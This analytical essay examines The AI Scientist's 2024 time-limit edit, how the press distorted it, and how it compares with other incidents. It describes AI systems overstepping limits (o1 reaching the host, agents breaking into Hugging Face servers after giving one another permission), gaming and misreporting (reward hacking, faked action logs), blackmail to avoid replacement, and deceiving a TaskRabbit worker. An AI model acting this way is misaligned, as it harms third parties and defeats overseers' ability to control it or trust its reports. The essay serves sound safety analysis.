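Dharna and colleagues explained in 2026 that The AI Scientist "was given the ability to modify experiment code", which is what it seems to have done. The developers' account in the same paper nevertheless repeats the phrase about the system's own execution script, and now calls the edits "sneaky ways to run code for longer". The word "sneaky", which was not in the 2024 post, suggests concealment, but the model had written out its plan to raise the limit before it made the change.

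### Ars Technica's three headlines

The title on Slashdot came from Ars Technica, a technology news site. Its reporter kept Sakana AI's phrase "own code" but dropped the word "tried", and so presented an attempt as something the model had done. In the line under the headline, however, the system only "attempted to change limits placed by researchers". A user of the discussion network Lemmy, return2ozma, posted a link to the article that preserves this line.

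Ars Technica appears to have revised the headline twice, noting that it did so for accuracy. In the second version the model "attempts to modify its own code", and in the third it "attempts to modify experiment code". It is unclear how soon after publication the site made these changes.

The first revision matched the headline to Sakana AI's wording, but it arguably misplaced the uncertainty. The model probably did change the file, since Sakana AI introduced the screenshots as modifications that the system had "made", but nobody outside the company knows whether the change gave the experiment any more time. "Modified experiment code in an attempt to extend runtime" would have been more accurate.

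The second revision mattered more because it removed the claim that the AI had modified itself. It could not convey that editing experiment code was the model's job, so readers who did not know this might still have pictured an AI tampering with a study.

Neither revision appeared in the Slashdot or Lemmy copies. Slashdot's discussion, now closed to new comments, still has the original title, and the Lemmy post had it more than a year later. Slashdot also quoted a passage of the article in which the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code". Readers who found the story through either site would have had to click through to Ars Technica to learn that the headline had changed.

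Several Slashdot readers doubted the headline. One asked whether the developers had let the model change code that affected its own operation. Another pointed out that nobody seemed to have told it what it could not edit, and a third said that endless recursion, in which a program keeps calling itself, used to be called a bug. They were mostly guessing from a short excerpt, but a later reading of the released code supported the first two. Other readers accepted the headline, and one wrote that the model "knew it was being tested and cheated to get more time".

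### What later articles added

That reader's idea of a test probably came from Ars Technica too. In the passage on Slashdot, the reporter wrote that Sakana AI had noticed the edits "during testing" and that the edits posed no immediate risk "in the controlled research environment". Sakana AI's launch post used neither phrase, and Lu and colleagues had admitted that they used very little sandboxing.

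Later articles described the setting as increasingly secure. The Ukrainian site hi-tech.ua's *The AI model arbitrarily changed its code to increase the time* (2024) still placed the episode in a controlled environment. A week later, Metro World News' *Skynet?* (2024) placed it during "a series of security tests". Talk Android's *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations* later placed it in a "secure testing environment". Readers of these articles could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the developers had set out to test whether the system would respect a limit.

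The edit was more ordinary than the headlines suggested, but the program that made it was probably less well isolated than they implied.

The Ars Technica reporter also warned that AI systems writing and running code unsupervised could break critical infrastructure or create malware, even by accident. Sakana AI had mentioned computer viruses in its post, but in a separate passage about ethics, and it had not mentioned infrastructure. Hi-tech.ua, Metro World News, Talk Android and Fudzilla, a technology news site, all mention both dangers, so they probably drew on Ars Technica, directly or through another article.

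Some outlets also attributed the Ars Technica reporter's own statements to the researchers. According to Fudzilla, "the researchers emphasise" that an AI need not be self-aware to be dangerous. Hi-tech.ua said they emphasised that the behaviour posed no threat in a controlled environment. The second misattribution is more serious because it presents a journalist's reassurance as the developers' own testimony about how well they had contained the program.

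Descriptions of the time limit changed as well. Sakana AI had written that the system's experiments took too long. Ars Technica described the system as seeking more time "to work on a problem", and Metro World News referred to a limit on completing "a task". *This Was Bound to Happen*, an article from the website The Daily Galaxy that the forum user Nerm_L had reposted by April 2025, described the AI as trying to extend "how long it could operate". The limit applied to a single experiment, and reaching it would not have switched off The AI Scientist. The Daily Galaxy's wording makes the program sound as if it was trying to survive, whereas giving an experiment more time suggests carelessness.

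Sakana AI's term "execution script" may have caused some of this confusion. An execution script can be any script that someone runs, including an experiment, but Metro World News and The Daily Galaxy called the file the AI's "startup script", which would mean the script that starts the AI. Metro World News credited its account to National Geographic, so the change in wording may have come from there or from a translation.

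Inspenet's *Shocking! AI in Japan reprograms itself to evade human control*, whose source was the Spanish newspaper La Razón, also shows signs of translation. In one subheading the AI "is rescheduled", presumably because Spanish *reprogramar* can mean either to reprogram or to reschedule. Inspenet and Metro World News correctly report a detail from the paper, that someone had to stop the relaunching script by hand, but they describe The AI Scientist as a tool for creating and checking texts. That description omits the experiments, so a reader has no reason to expect the program to edit any code except its own.

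The German technology site Basic Thinking (2024) merged the incidents, reporting that the model had changed its own code during one experiment and as a result had run for longer and been able to start itself. Neither of the developers' 2024 accounts establishes that the time-limit edit succeeded.

*El Cronista*, a Spanish-language business newspaper, added that Sakana AI had begun an exhaustive investigation, and that early signs indicated the AI had used its capacity for self-learning to adapt its behaviour. The developers' accounts mention no such investigation. The program also did not retrain the language models that wrote its code.

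The table compares the wording of six of these articles. The quotations from Basic Thinking and *El Cronista* are translations.

| Article | Date | Verb | Object edited | Research or test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Thinking | 21 August 2024 | "changed" | "its own code" | "during an experiment" |
| hi-tech.ua | 24 August 2024 | "arbitrarily changed" | "its code" | "controlled environment" |
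| Metro World News | 1 September 2024 | "modified" | "its programming" | "testing environment" |
| Fudzilla | Undated | "tried to modify", quoting Sakana AI | "its own code" | "controlled research environment" |
| Talk Android | Undated, probably 2025 | "rewriting" | "its own code" | "secure testing environment" |
| El Cronista | Undated | "modify" | "its own code" | No test or controlled setting |

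Fudzilla stayed closest to Sakana AI's account of the edit by quoting it, which meant repeating the phrase "its own code". The word "arbitrarily" in hi-tech.ua's headline may come from the paper, where Lu and colleagues wrote that the system tried to extend the limit arbitrarily. It may instead translate a word for acting without permission, which would make the headline an early version of the claim that the edit was unauthorized. Further down, the same article says the system changed "the code" to give an experiment more time, which is roughly accurate.

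The date of the Talk Android article has to be inferred from the posts on either side of it, which concern Netflix codes for 2025 and promotions for Samsung's S25 phone, released early that year. The article therefore probably appeared at least several months after the AI Scientist's launch, although its writer says that Sakana AI "recently unveiled" the system. A reader in 2025 could have taken the episode for a new incident. The Daily Galaxy's article, which was circulating in April 2025, gave no date for the episode either. These articles are poor evidence of how often AI systems do such things, since they are all based on the same few sentences from August 2024.

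### Whether anyone reported an escape

*El Cronista* came closest to reporting an escape. The web address of its article, which usually follows the headline, translates roughly as "Terminator has arrived: an AI rebelled and escaped the control of its programmers". The article calls the edit an act of digital rebellion and says that the AI had begun to operate autonomously. The escape is figurative, since the writer does not claim that the program reached or copied itself to another computer.

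Inspenet's headline similarly describes the AI as evading human control, but its article is about an overloaded system and a longer running time. Metro World News's writer worried that an AI might one day operate outside its limits but described these incidents as controlled. None of the articles in the table describes a literal escape.

The least reliable retellings added people and events. One website's article wrongly dated the launch of The AI Scientist to 2023 and described an attempt to "escape human oversight". It quoted an unnamed lead researcher as saying that the moment had been inevitable, and listed new security measures at Sakana AI, including kill switches. None of this is in the developers' accounts. The quotation resembles The Daily Galaxy's headline, "This Was Bound to Happen", and one may be a reworking of the other.

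### Mowshowitz's warning and the objections to it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, treated the episode as a warning, though a funny one. He enjoyed that "Sakana" sounds like the Hebrew word for danger. He had read the paper's section on safe code execution and saw its three main incidents together as a system giving itself more computing time, storage and copies of itself. To him this looked like instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same things, such as computing power, because these help with almost any goal.

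He did not claim that The AI Scientist was dangerous, and called the episode a "harmless toy example". He argued that if AI systems are going to get around restrictions, it is best to see this first when nothing is at stake, and that it would be foolish to ignore the case for that reason. People had once assumed that nobody would let an AI write and run code on its own with a connection to the internet. The developers had done roughly that, with very little sandboxing, and then published the results as bloopers.

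Mowshowitz's readers objected mostly to the evidence. The comparison with a junior engineer and the close reading of the released code both came from their comments. A third reader thought he was overconfident given how few details the developers had published, and added that the language models involved were generally poor at understanding their own situation.

They also disputed that the incidents fit the pattern of instrumental convergence, which requires the extra resources to help the system towards its goal. The extra checkpoints did nothing for the experiment, and the relaunching script made copies of an experiment rather than of the AI. Extending the time limit would have helped to finish the experiment, so that edit fits a weak version of the idea, in which a system removes whatever is stopping it. But the model was responding to one error message about one limit, so the edit does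 not show a general tendency to gather resources.

These objections don't undermine Mowshowitz's practical advice that anyone who lets an AI write and run code should at the very least sandbox it. The advice holds whether the model is scheming, confused or just careless, and the developers recommended the same thing.

The commenters then discussed why the correction had come from a reader. One complained that people who are pessimistic about AI rarely check the facts in arguments for pessimism, but demand much more rigour from the other side. Another disagreed, saying he had started to write much the same correction himself but stopped when he saw that someone had already made the right points. As on Slashdot, the correction was in the comments, so a reader who stopped at the end of the article would have missed it.

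### Alexander on why nothing seems alarming

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepted Jimmy Koppel's explanation that the model had merely been fixing an error. He thought it was "not literally false" to say that the AI had edited its own code to remove its limitations, but he did not think the edit deserved the excitement this description invites. He was interested in how quickly that excitement had faded.

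He compared it with the history of tests for machine intelligence. In the 1970s, some scientists suggested that a computer able to beat people at chess would be truly intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people decided that it had only searched through a great many moves. The same thing happened with the Winograd schema, a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Each time, the achievement seemed less like intelligence once people saw how the machine did it.

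Alexander thought the same was happening with danger. He wrote that people in 2010 would have seen a clear warning sign if an AI lied to its users, did things its creators had not programmed and did not want, edited its own code to gain power, or tried to hack its way out of a test. He argued that AI systems had now done all of these things, citing the AI Scientist's edit as one example, and that every case had turned out to have a dull explanation. He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and regards it as a job for the cybersecurity department. He concluded that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

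This argument is stronger than Mowshowitz's because it holds even if the edit was not sinister. Any behaviour of a computer program has an ordinary cause that an engineer can eventually find. If finding the cause is enough to dismiss the behaviour, no behaviour, however dangerous, will ever count as a warning. Alexander pointed out that this makes it hard to draw a red line.

But the AI Scientist is a poor example of people moving the goalposts. Early in his essay, Alexander played down the idea that the system had hacked itself, which he said was true only "in the weakest sense of the term". Later, when he needed an example of a feared behaviour that had really happened, he wrote that "now we have an AI editing its own code to remove restrictions". If the model edited an experiment file that it had been asked to edit, the sign people named in 2010 had not yet appeared in this case, and people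 who lost interest on learning the details were not moving the goalposts. Alexander also described the limit as the time allowed for writing a good paper, when it applied to one experiment, so even his sceptical essay had some of the imprecision of the press accounts.

People also have a good reason to be less afraid of a behaviour once someone has explained it. They worried about an AI editing its own code because they expected the cause to be a desire for power. When the cause turns out to be an error message and a missing instruction, the evidence for such a desire is weaker. Alexander partly accepted this, writing that he could not call the reaction wrong, since nobody should have concluded from ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, that the problem of intelligence was solved.

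But an explanation should reassure people only as far as it predicts what the system will do next. Koppel's mundane explanation would fail if a model kept raising the limit after someone had told it to keep to two hours. Alexander's worry about people who dismiss such behavior would then fully apply.

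## How the episode compares with staged tests and with breaches of outside systems

For *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues chose surprises that arose while researchers were studying something else, and mostly left out staged tests of whether an AI system would manipulate or coerce someone. The time-limit edit fits this rule because Sakana AI's developers were trying to produce research papers. The rule would exclude a scenario that gives a model the chance to blackmail someone. It would also exclude a 2024 experiment in which researchers had a model act as a stock trader at a simulated company, where it traded on inside information and tried to cover this up.

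The rule depends on what the researchers were studying, and has little to do with whether the behaviour had real effects. Several of the 26 anecdotes took place entirely in simulation. In one, programs playing hide-and-seek learned to exploit errors in the simulator's physics to ride on top of boxes and reach their opponents. Another anecdote comes from a test designed to measure memory. A team at Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of documents. Claude 3 Opus found it and remarked that someone might have put it there to see if the model was paying attention.

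There is a good reason to leave out staged tests: when researchers build a situation to draw out a behaviour, seeing it there is weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary work. But researchers can repeat a staged test many times and count the results, whereas an anecdote gives no rate. Dharna and colleagues say staged tests still matter for wider discussions of AI safety.

Someone who wants to know how serious an incident was needs to ask more than whether it was staged. Five questions cover most of what separates the AI Scientist's edit from better-known cases:

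1. Did the system carry out the action, or only describe it?
2. Did researchers design the run to provoke the action?
3. Had anyone told the system about the limit it crossed?
4. Did the action reach anything outside the environment assigned to the system?
5. Did it harm anyone?

The time-limit edit was a fairly mild case. The model very probably did change the file, but nobody had designed the run to elicit such an edit, and the developers reported no harm.

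### Tests with invented and real people

The behaviour in Anthropic's blackmail scenarios was much worse than in the Sakana case, but the situation was invented. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the design from the system card for Claude 4, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails from which it could learn that an engineer was about to replace it with a new system and that the same engineer was having an affair. According to the system card, the model would often threaten to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

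In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, which tested 16 models and found the problem in other developers' models as well as its own. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes simulated companies in which a model controlled an email account. Under enough pressure, leading models chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or avoid being replaced.

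A model in these tests could use an email account to make the blackmail threat, rather than only answer a hypothetical question about it. But the engineer did not exist, so the threat could not hurt anyone. The researchers had also supplied the motive, the secret and the means of using it. Whether the instructions prohibited blackmail matters less than whether they prohibited changing a time limit, because a competent assistant should not need to be told not to blackmail someone.

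These tests are therefore useful evidence of what a model may do when a harmful action would serve its goal, but poor evidence of how often a working model will meet such a situation. The Sakana case did arise during ordinary work, when a model met a time limit and tried to change it. But changing a time limit is so minor that the case is weak evidence of what the model would do if someone could get hurt.

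The one staged test that Dharna and colleagues include involved a real person. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Some press reports presented this as a model hiring a human on its own initiative.

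*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' own account of the test, shows that the evaluators arranged much of it. ARC Evals, which later became METR, was studying whether GPT-4 had the skills to copy itself and keep itself running. In the prompt, the evaluators told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a service that solves them. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the screen to it.

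The researcher also helped with the reasoning. The worker opened the account for a promised $20, but the login page then showed another CAPTCHA. The model planned to pass it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model went back to the worker.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. In reasoning the worker could not see, it decided that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The worker sent the answer to the second CAPTCHA, but the answer had expired by the time the model entered it. The researcher then ended the test to avoid bothering the worker further. GPT-4 had deceived the worker but had not managed to log in, and ARC concluded that the model was not reliable enough to replicate by itself.

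Nothing in the published part of the prompt forbids lying, and the deception had already begun with the false name. The harm was slight, since the worker got his money, a good review and a 10% tip. Still, the model misled a member of the public who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The time-limit edit was less staged than this test, but the test more directly affected someone outside the laboratory.

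### Getting round a broken test

An incident involving OpenAI's o1 is a closer technical comparison. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024, a month after Sakana AI's report, describes the incident, which occurred during a test of hacking skill. In each challenge, the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In this case, a bug had prevented the container that held the vulnerable system from starting, so the challenge was impossible as designed.

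While looking for the missing container, the model found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the software managing all the containers on the host machine. It briefly tried to repair the broken container, then used this access to start another copy in a way that revealed the flag. The model was a version of o1-preview that had not received the additional safety training given to the released version.

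OpenAI called this behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expected from a model. But it also saw elements of power seeking and instrumental convergence, since o1 had gained extra access and used it to reach its goal. The behaviour fits instrumental convergence better than The AI Scientist's surplus checkpoints did, because o1 needed access to the host machine to get the flag.

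Scott Alexander compared the two episodes in the Astral Codex Ten essay that quotes Koppel. He wrote that o1 "actually did some hacking", but he did not think it had gone rogue, because OpenAI had asked it to hack something and had not told it to leave the evaluators' own computer alone. He also blamed the poor configuration, which made the hack very easy. The model's other results support him. With 12 attempts at each challenge, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 2.5% of the professional ones.

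Whether o1 got outside its environment depends on which boundary is meant. The model went beyond its task by reaching the host machine, which was not its assigned target, but it remained inside OpenAI's evaluation system. OpenAI said that it had not relied on the separation between the containers and the host for security, and that the system had stayed secure. As with Sakana AI, this assurance comes from the developer, but OpenAI at least identified the boundary that failed and distinguished it from those meant to contain the model.

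A model may also tamper with a test that is working properly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that some models interfered with how a test timed or scored their runs. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. OpenAI's o3, a later model, reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of computer-based tasks. It did so in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, and in every run of one RE-Bench task.

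METR suggested that the difference might arise because models could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. This made the function easier to bypass, and may also have led the model to consider bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR used different software to run the model on them, so visibility may not be the whole explanation. But that explanation would fit the Sakana episode, in which the model could probably see the time limit too.

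Sakana AI's report doesn't give a rate like these. An anecdote could come from a model that cheats in 0.7% of its runs or from one that cheats in every run of a particular task, and those are different problems. METR acknowledged that it might have missed some instances, so its count may be too low.

Faking a time or a score is usually worse than extending a time limit, because it makes a result false. The METR cases are otherwise similar to Sakana's. The models actually carried out the actions, in ability tests that were not designed to invite cheating, and METR described no effect on outside systems.

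### From an evaluation to another company's servers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The main accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, worked on the METR investigation.

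The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each task requires an agent to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents separate from one another and from the internet, but they could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

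ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the target cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in the package service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that around 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

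The agents reached several systems outside their assigned environment. One was a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud-computing company. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In its account, OpenAI does not describe any of the models copying themselves to another company's machines.

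OpenAI's report names looking up solutions online as a main motive, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way of producing the flags. They believed the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the specified flaw. OpenAI agrees that this belief kept many of them going, and both reports conclude that it was wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

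The Sakana edit may have been just as useless if the harness enforced its own two-hour limit. In both cases, the software treated a task that could not finish as a failure, and the model had no approved way to stop and ask for help. OpenAI now says it is training its models to recognise broken tasks and ask for clarification or stop. The AI Scientist could have used a similar option when its experiment ran out of time.

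The most important difference is in the agents' instructions, which, according to METR, made it clear that they should use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. This was a rule about method, but permission to attack one program through one flaw hardly extends to another company's servers. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and another that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. The second went ahead after another agent posted a message giving it permission.

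Koppel's explanation of the Sakana edit, that a model shown an error will offer to remove it, does not explain this case, because the agents had a stated limit, noticed that they were crossing it and kept going for days. But some agents refused to take part once they had read the messages, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

METR also found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent had faked part of the log of its actions. The examples METR saw were small trials, and the reasoning it read was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. The faking was still an attempt at concealment, unlike the edit in the Sakana screenshots.

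This behavior does not show that the same models would act this way in ordinary use. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that the conditions of the evaluation contributed a great deal to the breach, even though nobody had designed them to produce one.

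The OpenAI incident also shows the risk of relying on a single barrier. OpenAI's isolation was much stronger than Sakana AI's seems to have been, but the agents still got out through the one service that needed an outside connection. OpenAI believes its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running on these evaluations.

METR's investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and needed AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential material, though METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions without saying so. METR's task did not include confirming OpenAI's account of which systems the agents under investigation had reached.

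Outsiders nevertheless know much more about this incident than about the Sakana edit. METR's team read messages and transcripts that OpenAI had not written for publication. Hugging Face had also disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, whereas no outside party was in a position to notice the Sakana edit.

Hugging Face lost control of servers and private data, but the full extent of the harm is less clear. OpenAI (2026) also mentioned an impact on other third parties in an update to its first public statement. It has said that the incident did not affect its own customers' data or the availability of its products.

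### Two separate distinctions

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, in that OpenAI had set the tasks and meant to score the results. But the agents broke into servers that belonged to a real company with real users. OpenAI's intent to run a test did not limit what the agents could affect, so it is unsafe to assume that nothing real happened because an event was "only a test".

Whether an action was real or simulated is a separate question from whether it stayed inside the assigned environment. The blackmail was simulated and stayed inside. The time-limit edit was real and, as far as anyone has reported, also stayed inside. The TaskRabbit test was staged, but the researchers deliberately connected it to a real person. The Hugging Face breach was real and went outside without anyone having arranged it. Researchers could also test for a simulated breakout by building a mock outside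 network and watching whether a model attacks it.

The o1 case shows that "inside" and "outside" can be a matter of degree. A system may leave its container but stay on the host machine, or leave the machine but stay within the company's systems. The Sakana edit did not go as far as what o1 did, because the model changed a file that the developers had given it to change. The edit is more like the reward hacking that METR counted than like the 2026 breach, though in all of these cases a model worked around an obstacle that it could have reported.

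| Case | Carried out? | Designed to provoke it? | Limit stated? | Reached outside? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's time limit, 2024 | Very probably, but perhaps without effect | No | Apparently only in the error message | No | None reported |
| Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, 2025 | Only within a simulated company | Yes | Obvious without a rule | No | None; the victim was invented |
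| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker, 2023 | Yes, with a researcher operating the browser | Yes, though the lie was the model's own | No rule against lying in the published part of the prompt | Yes, by arrangement | A worker misled, but paid |
| o1 and the broken challenge, 2024 | Yes | No; it was a hacking test with an accidental fault | None reported | Beyond its target, but within OpenAI's evaluation system | None reported |
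| Reward hacking found by METR, 2025 | Yes | No; these were tests of ability | Implied by the purpose of the task | None reported | False scores |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Yes | It was a hacking test, but not of outside systems | Yes | Yes, at Hugging Face and a Modal customer | Private data and credentials taken |

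## How the episode would resolve forecasting questions

People who write forecasting questions about dangerous AI behaviour usually want to exclude simulations, and many also want to exclude anything short of a break-in or an escape. The time-limit edit was not a simulation, because the model changed a real file during real work, but it was not a break-in or an escape either. It could therefore count under a question that excludes only simulations, though not under one that requires an escape. Questions that use words such as "unauthorized" or "circumvent" are harder to resolve, because the answer may depend on a rule that nobody has shown to exist.

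Many such questions are on Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities, or Manifold, where they trade shares in Yes and No, mostly for play money. People don't seem to have argued about the time-limit edit under any question on either site, though a comment under a small market would be easy to miss. Manifold's *Will a paper solely authored by an AI research agent* refers to Sakana AI's announcement, but it is about whether such a paper would get 100 citations by the end of 2025. Anyone who wants to know how a resolver would have treated the edit has to work it out from the written criteria.

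### Unauthorized access and escape

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) was about break-ins to other computers up to the end of 2024. It was open for one day that December, four months after Sakana AI's report. Its 29 forecasters put the chance at 5%, and it resolved No. The time-limit edit was certainly reported, and it was arguably independent, since nobody had asked for that particular change. But the model edited a file that its developers had given it, which is not access to another computer. The No resolution is therefore unsurprising, and it does not show how the resolver would have interpreted "unauthorized".

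A longer-running version, Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, extends the deadline to 2033. Its background text emphasizes actions that an AI's creators might not have predicted and that people typically see as morally wrong. The edit surprised the AI Scientist's developers, but few people would call raising a timeout immoral. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) more clearly excludes the edit, because it requires the AI to access systems "outside its designated environment".

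The word "unauthorized" is fairly easy to apply in these questions because other people's computers are off limits unless the owner gives permission. But when developers give a model a file to edit, they need to tell it what to leave alone.

Some writers call an action "unauthorized" without checking whether it broke a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic's Claude attacked real systems during a hacking exercise. Claude had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and the prompt set no boundaries on what it could access. The institute still called this "a clear case of unauthorized resource acquisition". That is reasonable when the systems belong to someone else. A resolver who used the word this way for the Sakana edit would be relying entirely on what the developers wanted.

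The Claude case also complicates questions that exclude simulations. The model had recognised that its action would be an attack on the real internet, but it concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. A question writer has to specify whether a simulation is defined by the model's belief or by the facts. The Sakana edit doesn't raise this problem, since nobody has suggested that the model thought its experiment was fake.

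Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which runs to the end of 2045, has unusually detailed criteria that require a case to meet four conditions.

| Condition | Does the time-limit edit meet it? |
|---|---|
| An official report, or major news coverage of official findings, describes the case | No; the press relied on the company |
| A deployed system, "not just a lab demo", gains or gives access to restricted high-risk systems or data on its own initiative | No; the edit came from the developers' own runs and opened up nothing restricted |
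| Nobody explicitly instructed the system to break in | Yes, though there was no break-in |
| An official body, or news coverage citing one, calls the event a serious security breach | No |

The criteria also exclude "pure red-team tests on fake or fully simulated systems", meaning trial attacks that have no real target. This would not have excluded the Sakana edit. A rule for borderline cases is more useful. Under that rule, the resolver should tend not to count incidents that are very ambiguous or thinly documented, and the edit is both.

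Questions about self-replication most clearly exclude the episode. One Manifold market resolves the same way as a Metaculus question on whether an AI system will copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030. At least ten of the devices must belong to a different person or company, and at least one copy must go on to copy itself. Copying can count regardless of permission or motive, even if it is accidental. The closest event in Sakana AI's report is the script relaunching itself, but this produced more copies of an experiment, apparently on one machine.

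Manifold's question *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of three computers, with the AI on each one installing AI software on the next "against the will of the entity which owns" it. It resolved No. The owner's will is easier to apply as a test than authorization because it doesn't require a rule. Sakana's developers did not want the model to raise the limit, so the edit would have met that condition. The episode still would not have counted, because the model never installed anything on a second computer.

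### Evading the developers' control

The edit comes closer to counting when a question is about control. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for the questions AI experts considered the best indicators of catastrophic risk. The question's list of "power-seeking behaviors" includes taking steps "to circumvent attempts by its developers (or end users) to curtail its activities". Read literally, this covers the edit, since a time limit arguably curtails a system's activities and a step can count even if it fails. Another item, "requisitioning a large amount of compute resources", does not fit, since two more hours for one experiment is not a large amount.

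The other criteria exclude the episode. They require the developers to have tried to disable or destroy the system after the behaviour, but Sakana AI released the program and went on to build successors. They also require that the developers created the system themselves and that it cost at least $5 million. The language models may have cost that much to train, but other companies made them. Sakana AI and its partners created the AI Scientist, but they have not reported a budget anywhere near that size.

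This question's title refers to a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, but its criteria require only that the attempt to shut the system down come after the power-seeking. If a company retired an expensive model for commercial reasons, and that model had once raised a timeout, a resolver who read the criteria literally could answer Yes.

Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* covered the months in which the episode became public, and it also resolved No. The question's author promised to use their best judgement and explained what they would look for:

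- **Good evidence.** The author would accept a clear case from a credible source with details they could see for themselves, and did not require complete certainty. Sakana AI's screenshots are probably good enough to show that the model wrote the edit.
- **Resistance to shutdown.** The limit ended one experiment, after which the program sent the model an error message and carried on. Nobody was about to switch off the AI Scientist.
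- **Concrete steps.** The action must have succeeded or had "a plausible chance of succeeding". Changing a file is more than talk, but it had no chance if the harness enforced the limit.
- **The real world.** The edit passes, since the criteria exclude only simulations. But one illustration describes an AI resisting shutdown "in a non-sandboxed environment", and the developers' statements about their sandbox conflict.
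- **Autonomy.** The criteria exclude behaviour that results from "explicit programming or prompting" or from deliberate attempts to elicit it. Nobody was trying to elicit the edit, but the harness had sent the model the timeout as an error to fix.

The requirement of resistance to shutdown is enough to exclude the edit. If the question had instead been worded "resisted a limit set by its developers", the ruling would have depended mainly on concreteness and autonomy. To judge concreteness, a resolver would need the early code, which is unpublished. Autonomy would depend on Koppel's point that a program which asks for errors to be fixed will get fixes, and a fair-minded resolver could decide it either way.

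Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* resolves Yes if a leading AI system that was not trained to cause harm causes or attempts "significant harm". The question's author reads "attempts" liberally and would count a chatbot that started advising people not to install security updates, but doubling a time limit is hardly an attempt at significant harm. Another example is an assistant that installs software to re-enable itself if anyone turns it off. The script that relaunched itself restarted an experiment, not the AI, so it does not match this example, though it might look similar.

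The edit exposes a contradiction in the definition of loss of control in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*. According to a notice above the definition, an AI wrote it. Loss of control includes operating "in ways not intended by its developers", but the question resolves No if the system was "operating as designed". The edit could fit both descriptions, because the developers did not intend it but had designed the program to send timeouts to the model for repair. The contradiction would not affect the ruling, because the question requires more than $100 million in damage during 2026, but it could decide the result of a question without that threshold.

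### What official definitions would do with the edit

A question writer could borrow an official definition instead of inventing new criteria. Two of the three definitions below date from after the episode, so applying them to it is hypothetical.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. As enacted in September 2025, the definition has four parts. Three of them require actual harm:

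- death or injury resulting from unauthorized access to a model's weights, or from changing or stealing them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model.

The time-limit edit meets none of these.

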